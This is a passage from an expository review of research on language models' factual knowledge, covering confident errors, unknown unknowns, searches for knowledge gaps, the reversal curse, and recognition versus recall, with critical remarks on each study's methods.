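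| Unconfident Unknown | The Stone Roses | Six other wrong bands, all different | 3 |
| May Confident Unknown | The Stone Roses | All wrong, with some repeats | 2 |
| Confident Unknown | The Stone Roses | The Stone Roses every time | 1 |

The "category score" is the average weight over all questions. The choice of weights is subjective and can give odd results. For example, a model with every fact Weakly Known scores 4, although its greedy answers are all wrong, while a model with half its facts Highly Known and half Confident Unknown scores 3.5.

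Fang and Tang tested models from the tiny Qwen2-0.5b to GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from HaluEval, a dataset for studying made-up answers. More accurate models had more Highly Known and Maybe Known facts and fewer in the three uncertain categories (Weakly Known, Unconfident Unknown and May Confident Unknown), but they also had more Confident Unknown facts. A user who repeated a question was therefore less likely to catch a stronger model's mistakes.

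The category score also diverged from accuracy during the training of two small Pythia models, falling at first and recovering later while accuracy rose steadily. Partly repeated wrong answers became more common until around training step 35,000, then less common.

As with SliCK, the exact shares depend on the number of samples and the temperature. Fang and Tang used temperatures of 0.5 and 1, apparently one for open models and the other for closed models, so comparisons between the two groups need some caution.

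One of their measurements is hard to reconcile with the definitions. Every output was wrong for Confident Unknown facts, yet they report that the top layers give the correct answer for these facts at rates of up to 0.31 in Llama-3-8b and 0.39 in Llama-2-7b, even though the top layer produces the model's output.

### KScope: five statuses and four tests

A single number for uncertainty can be the same for a model that favors one answer and a model that is split between two conflicting answers. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one model that assigns three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and another that assigns them 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. Both have an entropy of about 1.37 bits, so a method that locates the knowledge boundary by entropy, such as Wang and Lu's, couldn't tell them apart.

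KScope instead classifies a model's knowledge by its modes, the answer or answers with the highest probability. Knowledge is consistent if there is one mode, conflicting if several answers tie, and absent if all of them do. Consistent and conflicting knowledge each count as correct if the modes include the gold answer and wrong if they don't, which makes five statuses in total.

Nobody can observe the true probabilities, so Xiao and colleagues estimate them from 100 answers to 20 paraphrases of the question, at temperature 1 and with step-by-step reasoning. Their experiments use multiple choice with three options. Four statistical tests, each at the 5% level, then determine the status:

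1. If significantly more than half the answers are refusals or fall outside the options, knowledge is absent. With 100 answers, this takes at least 59.
2. If the valid answers could plausibly come from even guessing among the options, knowledge is absent.
3. If a tie between two leading options, with the third behind, fits the counts significantly better than even guessing, those two go on to the last test. Otherwise knowledge is absent.
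4. If one of the two leaders is significantly ahead of the other, knowledge is consistent. Otherwise it is conflicting.

Here is how the tests would sort some invented counts for the Boardwalk question:

| Oasis | The Stone Roses | Inspiral Carpets | Deciding test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 10 | 4: 70 is clearly ahead of 20 | Consistent correct |
| 46 | 44 | 10 | 4: 46 and 44 are too close | Conflicting correct |
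| 35 | 33 | 32 | 2: looks like even guessing | Absent |
| 10 | 46 | 44 | 4: 46 and 44 are too close | Conflicting wrong |
| 10 | 70 | 20 | 4: 70 is clearly ahead of 20 | Consistent wrong |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 3: no tied pair stands out | Absent |

The last row shows a flaw in the procedure. The model picks Oasis twice as often as either rival, and the second test rejects the hypothesis that it is guessing uniformly. But the third test only checks for two leading answers, and here there is one, so the procedure classifies the fact as absent.

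The statuses also depend on how many answers the researcher collects. With 100 answers, a split of 50, 40 and 10 counts as conflicting, but with 1,000 answers the same proportions would count as consistent, because the larger sample makes the lead statistically significant. Exact ties between probabilities hardly ever occur, so nearly every fact would become consistent with enough answers.

### What a supporting document changes

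Xiao and colleagues applied KScope to nine open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, two medical and two general. When the models were given no document, their knowledge was more often consistent than conflicting. When it conflicted, the modes usually included the right answer, though two options picked at random from three would include it two-thirds of the time.

Xiao and colleagues then gave the models a document containing evidence for the right answer. The share of consistent correct knowledge rose for every model and dataset, most on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and least on Hemonc, a set of questions about cancer treatments. The gaps between small and large models narrowed. However, the share of absent knowledge also rose for the smallest Qwen model on medical questions and for the Gemma models on Natural Questions, which the researchers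 attributed to the length of the documents.

Shortening the document while keeping its facts and the question's key words helped with every status except consistent wrong. For those questions, it worked better to name the source and tell the model to trust it over its own memory. Together, the two changes raised the rate of successful updates by 4.3 percentage points on average. Similarly, when Fang and Tang put the relevant fact in the prompt, the uncertain categories shrank but the share of Confident Unknown facts stayed high.

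### Confident mistakes about known facts

A model can also give a wrong answer with confidence when it has the right one. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, collected questions that three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered correctly six times out of six. Each prompt began with three example questions and answers. They then asked the same questions after various other openings, with one correct example instead of three. The table gives the range of error rates across the models:

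| Opening of the new prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to be truthful | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| A request in the voice of an invented person | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| A story about a weak student, with typos | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Three questions with wrong answers | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

For example, when asked for Greenland's national animal, Llama-3.1-8B first gave the gold answer, the polar bear. After an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate, it answered "Arctic fox". The instruction may not have caused the error, since the number of examples also changed. Six correct answers may also overstate how reliably a model knew some of these facts.

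Adding an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected 9% to 51% of these errors, depending on the model and the prompt. It corrected at most 3.2% of errors on questions that the model had failed six times out of six. This supports the distinction, but some of the contrast comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They picked the first group because the model answered those questions correctly under one prompt and wrongly under another, so another change of prompt had a good chance of restoring the right answer.

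In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested how often models are certain of wrong answers about facts they know. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next most probable token, and how much the meaning varied across samples. They set the threshold for "certain" where it best separated right answers from wrong ones, and between 10% and 40% of the errors on known facts still counted as certain. Training models to follow instructions made the problem worse. The most confident 20% or so of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-trained version.

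Mistral's confident errors on TriviaQA under two different prompts overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size, which suggests they weren't random. A filter that withholds uncertain answers would let many of these errors through.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found similar rates in *HACK* with prompts that resemble ordinary requests. The basic Mistral model answered wrongly on about 5% of the TriviaQA facts it knew, and about 18% of those errors were confident by the first-token measure. Confident errors therefore affected slightly under 1% of the facts it knew. On Natural Questions, the figure was closer to 4%.

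They also tested the labels by shifting the model's hidden states in a direction associated with correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known facts and 5% to 7% of errors on facts that the model had failed six times. If the model lacked those facts, the second figure should be close to zero. Either the model knew some of them despite failing six times, or the shift produced some lucky guesses.

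The Arctic fox question doesn't fit well in any of the quadrants. Under Cheng and colleagues' counting rules, it would be an unknown unknown because the model answered incorrectly. But the model can answer correctly under another prompt, which matches the 2024 survey's description of an unknown known.

### Two meanings of "unknown unknown"

Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* uses "unknown unknowns" to mean confident mistakes, as Han and colleagues do. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification*, which describes a public contest to find such mistakes, links them to evaluation datasets that contain too few of the ambiguous examples found in the real world, so developers don't find out how a model handles those examples.

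Consistent wrong answers are a problem with the model's confidence, while unknown unknowns are a problem with people's tests. The answer "Inspiral Carpets" is a confident error, but anyone who has tested the model on that question knows about it. Conversely, a model might say "I don't know" to any question about Manchester's jazz clubs, and its developers would miss that gap if they never thought to ask one.

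### Searching for untested mistakes

Random checks are an inefficient way to find rare mistakes. *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, considers a program that flags web pages containing hate speech. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains it, and the program misjudges 5% of the pages that do and 5% of those that don't. People would have to inspect about 20,000 pages to find one that the program missed, and they would also find about 1,000 false alarms.

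So they paid people to find pages that would fool the program, with a bonus of up to 50 cents that grew with the program's confidence in its mistake. In an early version, players saw the program's classification immediately and mostly submitted harmless pages that it flagged, because these were easier to find. They fixed this by splitting the task in two, one for each kind of mistake. For hate speech, 27% of the pages players submitted exposed an error, compared with 9% in a sample spread evenly over the program's confidence scores. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors players found, the program was 100% confident that the page was harmless.

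*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that chooses which of a model's confident predictions a person should check. In its example, an image classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats confidently labels a white dog as a cat. The algorithm groups the confident predictions by their features and confidence scores, then repeatedly picks a group and asks a person to label one item from it. It favors groups that have yielded many errors or that it has rarely sampled. On the cat and dog images, it soon concentrated on the white and brown dogs.

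As Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge, this works only if the errors cluster and the available features reveal the clusters. Without useful features, they note, no algorithm would do better than a blind search. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the two methods by deriving simple rules that approximate a model's confident predictions and challenging people with them.

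Language models need a different kind of search because nobody can list all the questions people might ask them. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) starts from 28.8 million paragraphs of Wikipedia. Its program, SEA (stochastic error ascent), has GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions about a few dozen paragraphs, then gives the questions to the model under test. When the model gets more than half the questions about a paragraph wrong, SEA finds similar paragraphs and tests those next. It drops lines of search that stop producing errors.

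Across eight models, 38% of SEA's questions produced errors, compared with 30% for an earlier method, AutoBencher. SEA also found 40.7 times as many errors as another method, Automated Capability Discovery, but that figure means little because it compares paragraphs with failed tasks. Five students checked 1,000 of SEA's questions and found that the source paragraph supported the recorded answer every time.

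SEA finds gaps that nobody had thought to test, but it doesn't check whether the model was confident. Some of the errors it finds may be scattered guesses, which Fang and Tang would call Unconfident Unknown. Researchers could easily combine the two methods by asking each failed question several more times and checking whether the wrong answer stays the same.

### What a search says about the errors it missed

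SEA is designed to search where these models fail, so its 38% can't be used to estimate how often they are wrong about Wikipedia. A failed search may mean that few errors remain, or that the remaining ones don't resemble those already found.

A random sample gives firmer information. If a model answers 300 randomly chosen questions correctly, its error rate on questions of that kind is probably below 1%. Random samples can also help estimate how many types of error nobody has seen. If there were 100 equally common types, about 37 would still be unseen after 100 randomly drawn errors, and about 5 after 300.

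In practice, nobody knows how many types there are, and some are much rarer than others. Biologists had the same problem with undiscovered species, and they estimated how many remained from the species they had seen only once or twice. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts how statisticians applied this idea to Shakespeare's vocabulary. His known works contain 31,534 different words, 14,376 of them used only once, which suggested that he knew at least 35,000 more. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a related method, the Good-Turing estimator, to predict how much more knowledge a language model would reveal if researchers kept asking.

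The simplest version of that estimator would work for errors too. If a researcher sorts 500 randomly drawn errors into types and finds 40 types with only one example each, the chance that the next error belongs to a new type is about 40/500, or 8%. The estimate doesn't reveal what the new type would be, and it fails for a search like SEA, which keeps returning to familiar kinds of error. It also covers only the questions that the researcher could have drawn, so sampling more Wikipedia paragraphs won't reveal a mistake about a band that Wikipedia doesn't mention.

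## Facts that are stored but not recalled

A search like SEA finds questions that a model gets wrong, but it doesn't show whether the model lacks the facts or just fails to recall them. To investigate this, Calderon and colleagues, whose paper supplied the Boardwalk question, test each fact in several ways, some much easier than others. They call the combined result a knowledge profile.

### Two tests and five profiles

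Each fact links a subject and an object, and the subject is whichever appears first in the Wikipedia article. A direct question asks for the object, and a reverse question asks for the subject. If an article mentions Oasis before the Boardwalk, the direct question is "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and the reverse question is "Which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk?"

The easy test gives the model the Wikipedia text that leads up to the object of a fact. In an example about the Scottish band Love and Money, the text names three former members of Friends Again who formed the band "along with bassist", and the model has to continue with "Bobby Paterson". A second version adds a question about the bassist to the end of the same text, because chatbots are better at answering questions than at completing sentences.

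The hard test consists of four closed-book questions, two direct and two reverse. Each pair has one wording close to Wikipedia's and one more casual. If $g(q)$ is the share of correct replies to $q$ (leaving out replies that are neither right nor wrong), $\mathcal{E}_f$ the two easy tasks for the fact $f$, and $Q_f$ the four questions, then

$$f \text{ is encoded if } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for some } q \in \mathcal{E}_f$$

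$$f \text{ is known if } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for all } q \in Q_f$$

The model takes the easy test without reasoning and the hard test both with and without it, which gives five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
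| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

Fewer than 0.5% of facts were known without reasoning but not encoded. Calderon and colleagues attribute these to noise or grading errors and leave them out.

### Building WikiProfile

The WikiProfile benchmark has 2,150 facts with ten questions each: the two easy tasks, the four closed-book questions, and a multiple-choice version of each of those four. Gemini 2.5 Pro built most of it. The model proposed 33,709 possible objects from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, and kept 12,031 after checking that the preceding text allowed only one answer, and that this answer was hard to guess and wouldn't change over time. "South Africa", for example, is too easy to guess if the text has just said that an airline is based in Johannesburg.

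The researchers took 5,000 of these, balanced by topic and type, and had Gemini write the questions. Reversing a question often makes it ambiguous. For example, many films may have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the reverse question about one of them also names its director. The researchers then had Gemini check each closed-book question against Google Search, and they discarded any fact with even one bad question.

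About 2,200 facts remained. The researchers inspected 237 that included a question all four of their strongest models had failed, and removed 43 of them. They also checked a sample of 50 facts that three of the four models got wrong and found three errors, so a few of the remaining recall failures probably come from faulty questions.

The study tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, with and without reasoning, and collected eight responses to each question, for a total of about 4.5 million responses (13 × 2 × 2,150 × 10 × 8).

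### What the models encoded and recalled

The table gives percentages of facts for seven of the models. It omits inference without encoding, which was at most 1% for these models.

| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
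| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about 26% of all facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall about 34%. Newer models do not necessarily do better, since GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5 on every measure. The facts come from the openings of Wikipedia articles, which developers are likely to include in training data, so other collections can contain a much higher share of unknown facts.

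The smallest Gemma model directly recalled 6% of the facts it had encoded and the largest 47%, so by this measure recall improved a great deal with size. Calderon and colleagues conclude from the same models that a larger model stores more but doesn't necessarily recall better. That conclusion depends on measuring recall failures as a share of all facts, which rose from 13% in the smallest model to 32% in the largest. But the largest had also encoded five times as many facts, so there were more that it could fail to recall.

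Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% and 63.3% of those encoded facts, respectively. The gap is 5 points for encoding and 21 for recall, which supports the view that most of the benchmark's rare facts are stored but hard to recall. But encoding failures were eleven times as common for rare facts as for popular ones (5.5% against 0.5%), while failures of direct recall were 2.4 times as common. Encoding scores this close to 100% leave little room for a gap in points, so a harder encoding test might show a larger one.

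### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that a model can learn a fact in only one direction. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*, with 30 paraphrases of each. When the name always came first in training, the model gave the right description for 50% of names but the right name for 0% of descriptions. When the description came first, the model scored 96.7% in the trained direction and 0.1% in the other. For the name-first facts, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one when given the description. Models could reverse a fact without trouble when it was in the prompt.

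Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. It identified celebrities' parents 79% of the time, but for the resulting 1,573 parent-child pairs, it could name the child from the parent in only 33%, even with ten attempts per pair. The researchers call this evidence tentative because they don't know what GPT-4's training data contained.

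Other researchers looked for causes and remedies in training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reverse test where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and got far better results on reversal tasks.

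The reversal curse is much weaker on WikiProfile, probably because training data often contains real facts in both orders. Of the facts it encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% on direct questions and 74.0% on reverse ones. With multiple choice, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues write that "the reversal curse is a recall problem," arguing that models without the reverse link should fail in any format.

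Multiple choice may not test the reverse link at all, though. A model that sees Oasis among four bands can start from each name and recall where that band first played, which uses only the forward link. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found evidence for this by fine-tuning six models on the same kind of invented facts:

| Order in training | Naming the person, open question | Picking the person from four names |
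|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3–3.9% | 65–78% |
| Description first | 85–94% | 22–31% |

The second row is surprising because the models could name the person unaided, but did little better than guessing when they saw the options. When Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models usually began with a name. Starting with a name helps if the training text put the name first, but not if the model can only get from the description to the name. The multiple-choice results on WikiProfile are therefore good evidence that the models have the facts in some form, but weak evidence that they can connect names and descriptions in both directions.

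### From passing the easy test to storage

Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from how they are defined. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing each task and each question, independently of the others. It would then encode 1 − 0.2² = 96% of facts but know only 0.8⁴ = 41%, even though all the tests are equally hard. In practice, a model that passes one test is more likely to pass the others, so the effect is smaller. Without reasoning, GPT-5 fails the four-question test on about 35% of the facts it encodes. Counting only the direct questions lowers this to 17%, so about half of the gap remains.

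Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between the two wordings in any of 104 comparisons. But two wordings can be equally hard on average and still cause errors on different facts, and the rule counts every such error as a failure. The researchers also tried thresholds other than 0.5. Even at 0.99, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures made up a larger share of errors.

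A stricter threshold doesn't rule out guessing, because a model can make the same good guess eight times. The context has a median length of 100 words, which can be a considerable hint. The instructions for filtering out easy items give as a suitable example a passage about the Panathenaic Stadium in Athens, which after refurbishment hosted the ceremonies of the "first modern Olympics". A model could infer that ending from general knowledge, though it could hardly guess Bobby Paterson that way. Calderon and colleagues limit guessing with these filters and by switching off reasoning, but they don't report how often models pass the easy test on facts they can't have learned, such as events after their training. That rate would show how much guessing remains.

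Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, use a similar control for a smaller hint. Giving 16 open models the first token of the right answer corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on answers of two or more tokens. As they point out, someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris.

For four of the models, they therefore also tried a wrong first token on questions where the right one wasn't among the model's likely candidates. The wrong token came from another question's answer of the same type, and the model had given it about the same probability as the right one. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 74% of questions after the right token and 78% after the wrong one, so a changed answer is little evidence that the model knew the fact. But the four models continued the right token more confidently than the wrong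 one in 60% to 67% of cases, where a model with no relevant knowledge should do so in about 50%. The models seem to have some relevant knowledge, though a preference this modest doesn't show that they have each fact stored.

It is also unclear what "stored" means. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo 3 7B, testing each in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions and multiple choice. If all formats drew on one stored copy, a fact that the model could produce in one format should appear in another as soon as the model was competent at that format. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, the fact did not appear at that point.

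They also searched other models for small sets of components that mattered for one fact in one format. For countries' official languages in OLMo 2 7B, removing such a set cut accuracy in the target format by 29% to 89% but changed accuracy on the same fact in other formats by at most 8%. A model that can complete the paragraph about Love and Money but can't answer a question about it may therefore have learned the fact only in the first format, rather than failing to retrieve a fact it had stored for use in any format.

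### Reasoning as an aid to recall

In the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, compared with at most about 20% of those not encoded. These figures count only gains, and some facts were recalled without reasoning but not with it. Correct answers from these models also became more consistent, so Calderon and colleagues rejected the explanation that reasoning merely makes answers more varied and a correct one more likely to turn up. In the Gemma models, which were prompted rather than trained to reason, correct answers became less consistent.

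It is harder to tell whether the models recalled the facts or inferred them. The contrast between encoded and unencoded facts is consistent with recall, but inference could also explain it, because a model that lacks a fact probably also lacks the related facts it would need to infer it. The researchers partly acknowledge this. The comparison group is also small, with only about 100 unencoded facts for GPT-5.

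In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning helps with simple questions. They switched reasoning on and off in three models and drew up to 100 answers per question. Reasoning consistently raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer, in some cases nearly doubling it. Questions labeled as complex didn't benefit more than simple ones, so breaking a problem into steps is unlikely to be the main explanation for the gain.

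Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation. When Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning was replaced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, the model was more accurate than without reasoning, at 26.2% against 20.6% on one dataset and 55.4% against 45.7% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less. On the first dataset, accuracy rose with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then fell.

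The content of the reasoning matters as well. When asked for the 10th king of Nepal without reasoning, the model wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered "Birendra". It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the prompt contained the facts from its reasoning, except any that gave away the answer. Across both datasets, such lists of facts helped more than filler of similar length.

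Listing facts can also mislead a model, because some of the facts it lists are wrong. On the first dataset, 41.4% of answers were correct when every listed fact was correct, and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Differences in question difficulty explain part of this gap, but some of it remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

Elhelo and colleagues offer another explanation, that reasoning lets a model use what it has stored for other formats. On questions about which country a landmark is in, removing the components for the tested format lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy by 20% to 72% without reasoning, but by only 12% to 30% with it. Removing the components for whichever other format mattered most lowered accuracy by at most 8% without reasoning, but by 11% to 31% with it.

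Models don't necessarily reason in the way that best helps recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that even models trained to reason answer factual questions better when told to think step by step, and that reinforcement learning can improve their recall further. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make direct answers more reliable by rewarding the rare correct answers a model already produces. This can't help with a fact that never comes up in sampling, because there is no correct answer to reward.

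## Recognizing an answer and recalling it

A model that can't answer "Which band first played at the Boardwalk?" may still pick Oasis from a list of four. Psychologists found the same gap between recognition and recall in people long before anyone tested for it in language models.

### Available and accessible memories

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, distinguished available memories, which are stored, from accessible ones, which the person can also retrieve at that moment. They played recorded word lists to 929 high-school students. The recordings named a category before its words, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon", and half the students saw the category names again when they wrote down what they remembered. On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, students who didn't see the names again recalled about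 16 words on average, and those who did recalled almost 20 more.

Few of the extra words can have been guesses. On one list of 24 words, the cues added 1.7 correct words on average, and Tulving and Pearlstone estimated that guessing from the category names would explain only about 0.16 of them.

They used cues because a recognition test shows the whole word, so it can't reveal whether people had stored enough to produce it. They therefore called comparisons of recognition and recall "only partly relevant" to their question. The same objection applies to multiple-choice tests of language models.

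In the same year, Brown and McNeill read definitions of 49 rare words to 56 students for *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*. Anyone who felt on the verge of remembering a word had to guess its first letter and number of syllables. Students searching for "sampan" thought of "Saipan", "Siam" and "sarong". In cases where the intended word later became clear, students had guessed its first letter correctly 57% of the time. Brown and McNeill considered these tip-of-the-tongue states a small subclass of the cases in which people know a word but can't recall it.

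### Why recognition is usually easier

Recalling an answer requires a model to produce it from everything it could say, while recognizing it only requires ranking it above a few alternatives. For example, a model asked which band played a certain gig at the Boardwalk may have learned only that the venue was in Manchester. It could still pick Oasis from a list with ABBA, Nirvana and the Beatles, but it would have more trouble if the other options were the Stone Roses and Inspiral Carpets, who are also from the Manchester area.

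The options alone can even give the answer away. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a soda can listed with Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a classifier trained and tested on answer options alone scored 83% on a version of TruthfulQA. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared the two formats on news questions and treats multiple-choice scores as upper bounds on chatbots' performance in open-ended use.

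To make lucky guesses less likely to pass, researchers can repeat a four-option question with the options in four different orders, so that the right one appears once in each position, and require at least three correct choices. If a model guessed afresh each time, its chance of passing would be

$$4\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^3\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right) + \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^4 = \tfrac{13}{256} \approx 5\%$$

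Models don't make a new guess each time the options are reordered. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on words the models had failed to name, showing the options in four orders. The models chose the same word in at least three of the four orders for 96% of the English words and 93% of the Chinese ones. Given this consistency, the chance of passing by luck was about 24% in English and 23% in Chinese. Changing the order therefore catches a model that always picks option A, but it does little to catch one that keeps picking the right word by luck. The models passed on 88.7% of the English words and 78.4% of the Chinese ones, so luck explains only a small part of their success.

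Recall is sometimes easier than recognition. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving had 16 people learn 48 pairs of words until they got through the list perfectly twice. They then failed to recognize about 10% of the words they had learned to recall. He concluded that recall can be higher when its test provides better cues. Similarly, Lin and colleagues' models could name a person from a description but did little better than guessing when given four names to choose from.

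### Words that models recognize but can't name

In one of Xia and colleagues' examples, the task is to name the word for the belief that countries should manage their international relations without consulting others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times. When given four options, it chose the correct word, "unilateralism", in all four orders tested.

The full dataset has 2,406 dictionary definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese. Xia and colleagues removed proper nouns and definitions that gave the word away. They also had a model reword the definitions so that the tested models couldn't simply match a dictionary entry. The same model listed other acceptable answers. They tested four Qwen 2.5 models and two Llama 3.1 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

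Each model tried to name each word 21 times, once with greedy decoding and 20 times at temperature 1. If no attempt produced an acceptable answer, the word counted as a persistent failure. This happened with 15% to 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones, depending on the model. (The researchers built the Chinese set to be harder, so the difference isn't a fair comparison of languages.)

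The researchers then sorted the failures with the four-order test. They counted a word as recognized if the model chose it in at least three orders and as unrecognized if the model chose it in at most one, leaving out words chosen in exactly two. Recognized words outnumbered unrecognized ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese, whereas chance alone would give roughly 1 to 3.

Much of this recognition could come from matching definitions to options. When Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with the wrong word that best fitted the definition, models consistently chose the replacement for 28% to 41% of items. When the right word was an option, models chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the replacement.

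Stricter tests shrank the ratio considerably:

| Test | Models | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original options | 6 | 11.2 : 1 | 4.9 : 1 |
| Wrong options that fit the definition better | 6 | 5.7 : 1 | 3.2 : 1 |
| Original options | 4 | 10.0 : 1 | 4.3 : 1 |
| Better wrong options, and the model must also define the word correctly | 4 | 3.9 : 1 | 1.7 : 1 |
| The same, but with every other failure counted as unrecognized | 4 | 1.7 : 1 | 0.65 : 1 |

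The fourth row leaves out words that a model recognized but couldn't define. The last row includes them, so it is easier to interpret. In that row, the models passed both tests on about 63% of the English words they had failed to name and 39% of the Chinese ones. The headline ratio of 11.2 to 1 depends heavily on easy options, but the models still recognized many of the words they had failed to name.

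### What the first letter recovers

Like Tulving and Pearlstone, Xia and colleagues mainly use a test that requires producing the word. After a persistent failure, they gave the model the word's first letter in English, or its first character in Chinese, and drew 20 more samples. The model would have produced some words in 20 more samples even without the hint, so they also reran the original prompt.

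| Next attempt | English words recovered | Chinese words recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The correct hint therefore added about 50 percentage points in English and 30 in Chinese. Qwen2.5-72B produced "unilateralism" in all 20 samples when given the letter "u". Models did worse with the wrong hint than with no hint, as we would expect if they follow the hint, since the right word doesn't start with the hinted letter.

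Many definitions fit several words, but this does not fully explain why the hint helped. Three annotators checked the English failures and judged that only 330 of 640 definitions clearly fit only one word. The hint still added 50.5 points on those 330.

With the hint, the models also produced many words they had failed to recognize. In English they produced 49% of these words, compared with 63% of the words they had recognized. In Chinese the figures were 25% and 36%. Recognition is therefore a rather poor guide to whether a model can produce a word when given a hint, and failing a recognition test is weak evidence that the model doesn't have the word.

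Asking for step-by-step reasoning without a hint also helped. With five samples per method, it recovered 31 percentage points more of the English words than simply trying again, but only 6 points more of the Chinese words.

### Retrieval or a narrower search

A model might use the first letter to retrieve a particular word, or it might go through the words it knows that start with "u" and find one that fits the definition. Xia and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by giving hints for other targets.

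The researchers first made up words and definitions for them. Given the first letter or character, four models produced the made-up word in 0 of 1,600 English cases and 1 of 1,596 Chinese ones. The models weren't building new words from the hint, but the prompt asked for a real word, so they would have gotten the same result by searching through real vocabulary.

The researchers also tested decoys, which were real words that nearly fit the definition. Given a decoy's first letter, the models produced the decoy for 14% to 21% of English items. Given the right word's first letter, they produced the right word for 53% to 73% of the same items. When both were graded equally strictly, the models produced the right word 2.0 to 2.9 times as often as the decoy in English and 1.6 to 2.0 times as often in Chinese. A search for words that fit the definition would also favor the right word, because it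 fits better.

The most informative comparison uses decoys that fit about as well as the right word. In English, the right word still came out more often (62% against 33%), which is harder to explain by search alone. But this result is based on only 44 words, and the margin of error puts the difference anywhere from 8 to 48 points. In Chinese, there was almost no difference (32% against 31%), so the question remains open.

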